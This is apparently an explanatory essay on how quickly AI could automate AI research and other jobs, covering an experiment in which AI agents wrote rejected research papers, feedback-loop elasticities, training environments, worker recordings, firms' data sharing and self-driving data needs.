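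The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started from much the same ideas as the authors but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the drafts, rejected every version and raised many of the faults the authors later criticized. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could have run more experiments and collected much better evidence, but they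 didn't see that they needed it.

Learning this kind of judgement by trial and reward could take a long time. If each attempt lasts six days, 1,000 rounds in sequence take more than sixteen years, not counting the time people need to grade the papers. A reliable AI reviewer could make this much faster, since it could criticise a plan in its first hours as well as grade finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues see weak evidence for such a reviewer in their results. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

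Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though both companies have since released newer models. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving things a computer can measure, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

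### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much AI would have to speed up its own improvement for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. Their condition multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each effect is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research is the r that Davidson uses. Suppose that r is 1.5, that a 1 per cent gain in AI ability raises research effort by 0.8 per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises AI ability by 0.5 per cent. The product of the three elasticities is 0.6, which is below 1, so progress would gradually slow unless the company added people or chips.

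To check whether this condition holds, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents came out, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point.

This shortfall is much smaller than the five- to tenfold shortfall Naam estimated, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. However, their 9 per cent figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If AI helps more with engineering than with other parts of research, as Kirgis and colleagues' test suggests, the gain for research as a whole is smaller.

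Even after crossing the threshold, progress might accelerate only temporarily. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI might be good at improving only one of them because its results are easy to check. Making that process 100 times more efficient would still leave 50.5 per cent of the original computation. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

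They also consider an acceleration that stays mostly inside AI research. AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms but, for lack of data, become more useful in the wider economy only slowly. Selling AI would ease the shortage, because AI that does more work brings in more money and data, but they expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one inside AI research. How much slower depends on what it takes to collect data about ordinary jobs.

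### Demonstrations and training environments

Laboratories already pay experts to demonstrate skilled work. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of demonstrations. Patel found advertisements for Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews, and consultants to write market research.

A training environment lets a model practise on its own. It contains a task, the software needed to do it and an automatic check of the result. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, as saying that one engineer spends about a week on each, starting from a single mistake by a leading model.

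Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations and a model makes 100 different kinds of mistake in each. At Mechanize's pace of one engineer-week per kind of mistake, fixing them all would take 100,000 engineer-weeks, or ten weeks for 10,000 engineers. That is a large project, but AI companies could afford it, and AI could probably do much of the programming.

Gathering the data takes time because developers find a model's mistakes by trying it out, and the corrected model then gets further and makes new ones. If each round took one week of building and three weeks of training and trials, twenty rounds would take about a year and a half, no matter how many engineers the developer hired. Training environments also need a check that a computer can apply. An engineer can write one to test whether a spreadsheet balances, but it is much harder to write one to test whether a client will still be glad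 of a piece of advice in five years.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson proposes recording people at work instead. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people who do the same job wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. 1,000 people working for four months adds up to about 333 years of employment, or about 667,000 hours of recordings at 2,000 working hours a year. Covering 1,000 jobs this way would take a million volunteers.

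Whether 667,000 hours of data is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. Millions of hours have not been enough for robots, so 667,000 may not be enough for current methods in many jobs. But if an AI learned as efficiently as a person who becomes good at the job in two years, it would have more than 150 times the data it needed. Davidson expects AI to be that efficient by then. If it isn't, gathering enough data would take longer than his four months.

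The total also doesn't show what the recordings would miss. The table shows how many examples of an event they would contain on average, and how many there would be in four months of recordings of someone whose job nobody else has.

| How often the event happens to one worker | 1,000 people for four months | One person for four months |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 4,000 | 4 |
| Once a year | 333 | 0.3 |
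| Once in a 40-year career | 8 | 0.008 |
| Once in 1,000 years of work | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

Recording many people works very well for common problems. It also does better than a human career on fairly rare ones, since eight examples of a once-in-a-career emergency are more than any one worker sees. But the averages assume that events are spread evenly over time and across workers. Recordings from September to December would contain no spring planting or end-of-year school exams, and a recession or an epidemic might not appear in any of them.

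A bigger gap is that results can arrive long after the work is recorded. A loan officer's recording shows her approving a loan, but the borrower may not default for three years. The bank's old files contain both the loan and the default, yet they seldom show what else she looked at or why she hesitated. Developers could combine old files with new recordings of how people work, but a learner would still have to guess which habits caused the good results.

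More volunteers don't help with jobs that only one person does, such as looking after a factory's one-off machine. Davidson accepts that the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice, which would be slower. In four months, it would get only four months of experience.

Recordings also show competent people, who rarely make beginners' mistakes, so an AI that learned from them may not know how to recover from its own. As Reed argues, it would have to practise on real work, and it would need someone's permission to do so.

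### Whether firms will share their data

Many firms keep their customers because they know how to do something their competitors don't. If they let an AI company train on their records, the AI company could sell that knowledge to their competitors. These firms are unlikely to agree, and AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought sets out two ways around this. One is for the AI company to pay enough. Suppose a firm expects to make $100 million in future profits, and its data would be worth $1 billion to the AI company, which could use it across the whole economy. Any price in between would leave both better off, and the AI company could pay in its own shares. Today the data is worth much less to the AI company, which may be why few firms sell. But Davidson concedes that a firm might hold out for nearly the full $1 billion, or that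 its owners might want to keep running their business.

He has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which the AI company would train a model on one firm's data and only that firm could use it. The firm would keep its advantage, but the AI company could no longer pool experience from the whole industry. If the 1,000 recorded workers were split evenly among 50 firms, each firm's model would learn from 20 people. Four months of recording would give it less than seven years of experience, and collecting 333 years of experience would take almost 17 years.

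How much a refusal matters therefore also depends on sample efficiency. If a learner needs hundreds of years of experience, gathering it requires either the cooperation of many firms or a long wait. But 20 people could supply two years of experience in about five weeks, so one willing firm would be enough for a learner that needs only that much.

Even exclusive deals could fail, because firms may not trust the AI company to keep its word, employees may resist training their replacement, and laws may restrict what firms can do with customers' data. Davidson thinks competition would overcome most of this resistance, since firms would find it hard to keep refusing once a rival had adopted AI. That seems plausible for software or accounting firms, but tax offices and public hospitals don't face this kind of competition.

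Reed hopes that firms will use the bargaining power their data gives them. But he suggests that AI companies may avoid bargaining by going into business themselves, one industry at a time. They would own all the data this way, but they would first have to build or buy the businesses and wait for their results.

### Learning to drive

Driving is a job that AI has learned more slowly than people, both per example and per hour. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving system, which still needs a person to supervise it. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the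 public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

| | Hours at 30 miles an hour | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, public roads | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla, supervised | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

The last column allows for what a teenager already knows about roads, objects and other people, assuming 16 waking hours a day. Patel claims that even with this allowance, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. Tesla's mileage fits that range, but Waymo's reaches it only if we include simulated miles.

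None of these figures shows how many miles the systems needed to learn. Waymo's cars drove many of their miles in its taxi service, after they had learned to drive, and a car learns very little from an hour on an empty motorway. The time needed to collect the miles doesn't explain the eleven years either, since a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would cover 200 million miles in less than two years. Much of the remaining time must have gone into designing the system, finding out where it failed and making sure it was safe enough to use without a driver.

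Proving that a self-driving car is safe takes a lot of driving, however well the system learns. In the United States, very roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death for it to be 95 per cent confident that they do no worse. Even if a car learned to drive perfectly in 20 hours, its maker would still need those miles, unless it could convince regulators in some other way. Simulated crashes and minor real ones provide some evidence sooner. We don't require anything like this of a teenager because we assume she will drive much as other people do, which nobody can yet assume about a new AI.

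A rival explanation for the gap is that only a small network fits on a car's computer. The Chinchilla scaling law gives an idea of how much extra data a small network might need, though nobody has shown that driving follows it. Under this law, a model half the compute-optimal size needs about 2.4 times as much data to reach the same loss, and a model a fifth of that size needs about 26 times as much. Below roughly a tenth, no amount of data is enough, because the loss from the model's small size alone is too high.

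If self-driving systems needed billions of miles mainly because their networks must be small enough to run in a car, those miles would be weak evidence about how well AI can learn. A larger network in a data centre should then be able to learn to drive from far fewer miles, which a company could test in a simulator. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he thinks AI still lacks the necessary learning method. A lack of imagined practice can't fully explain the need for so many miles, since Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned world models.

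Most office work should be easier than driving in these respects. The model can run in a data centre, and a person can usually catch mistakes in a contract or a spreadsheet before they do any damage. A firm can therefore start using an AI that still makes mistakes and let it learn from them. Surgery and running a chemical plant are more like driving, because it could take years to show that even an AI that learned as quickly as a person was safe to leave unsupervised.
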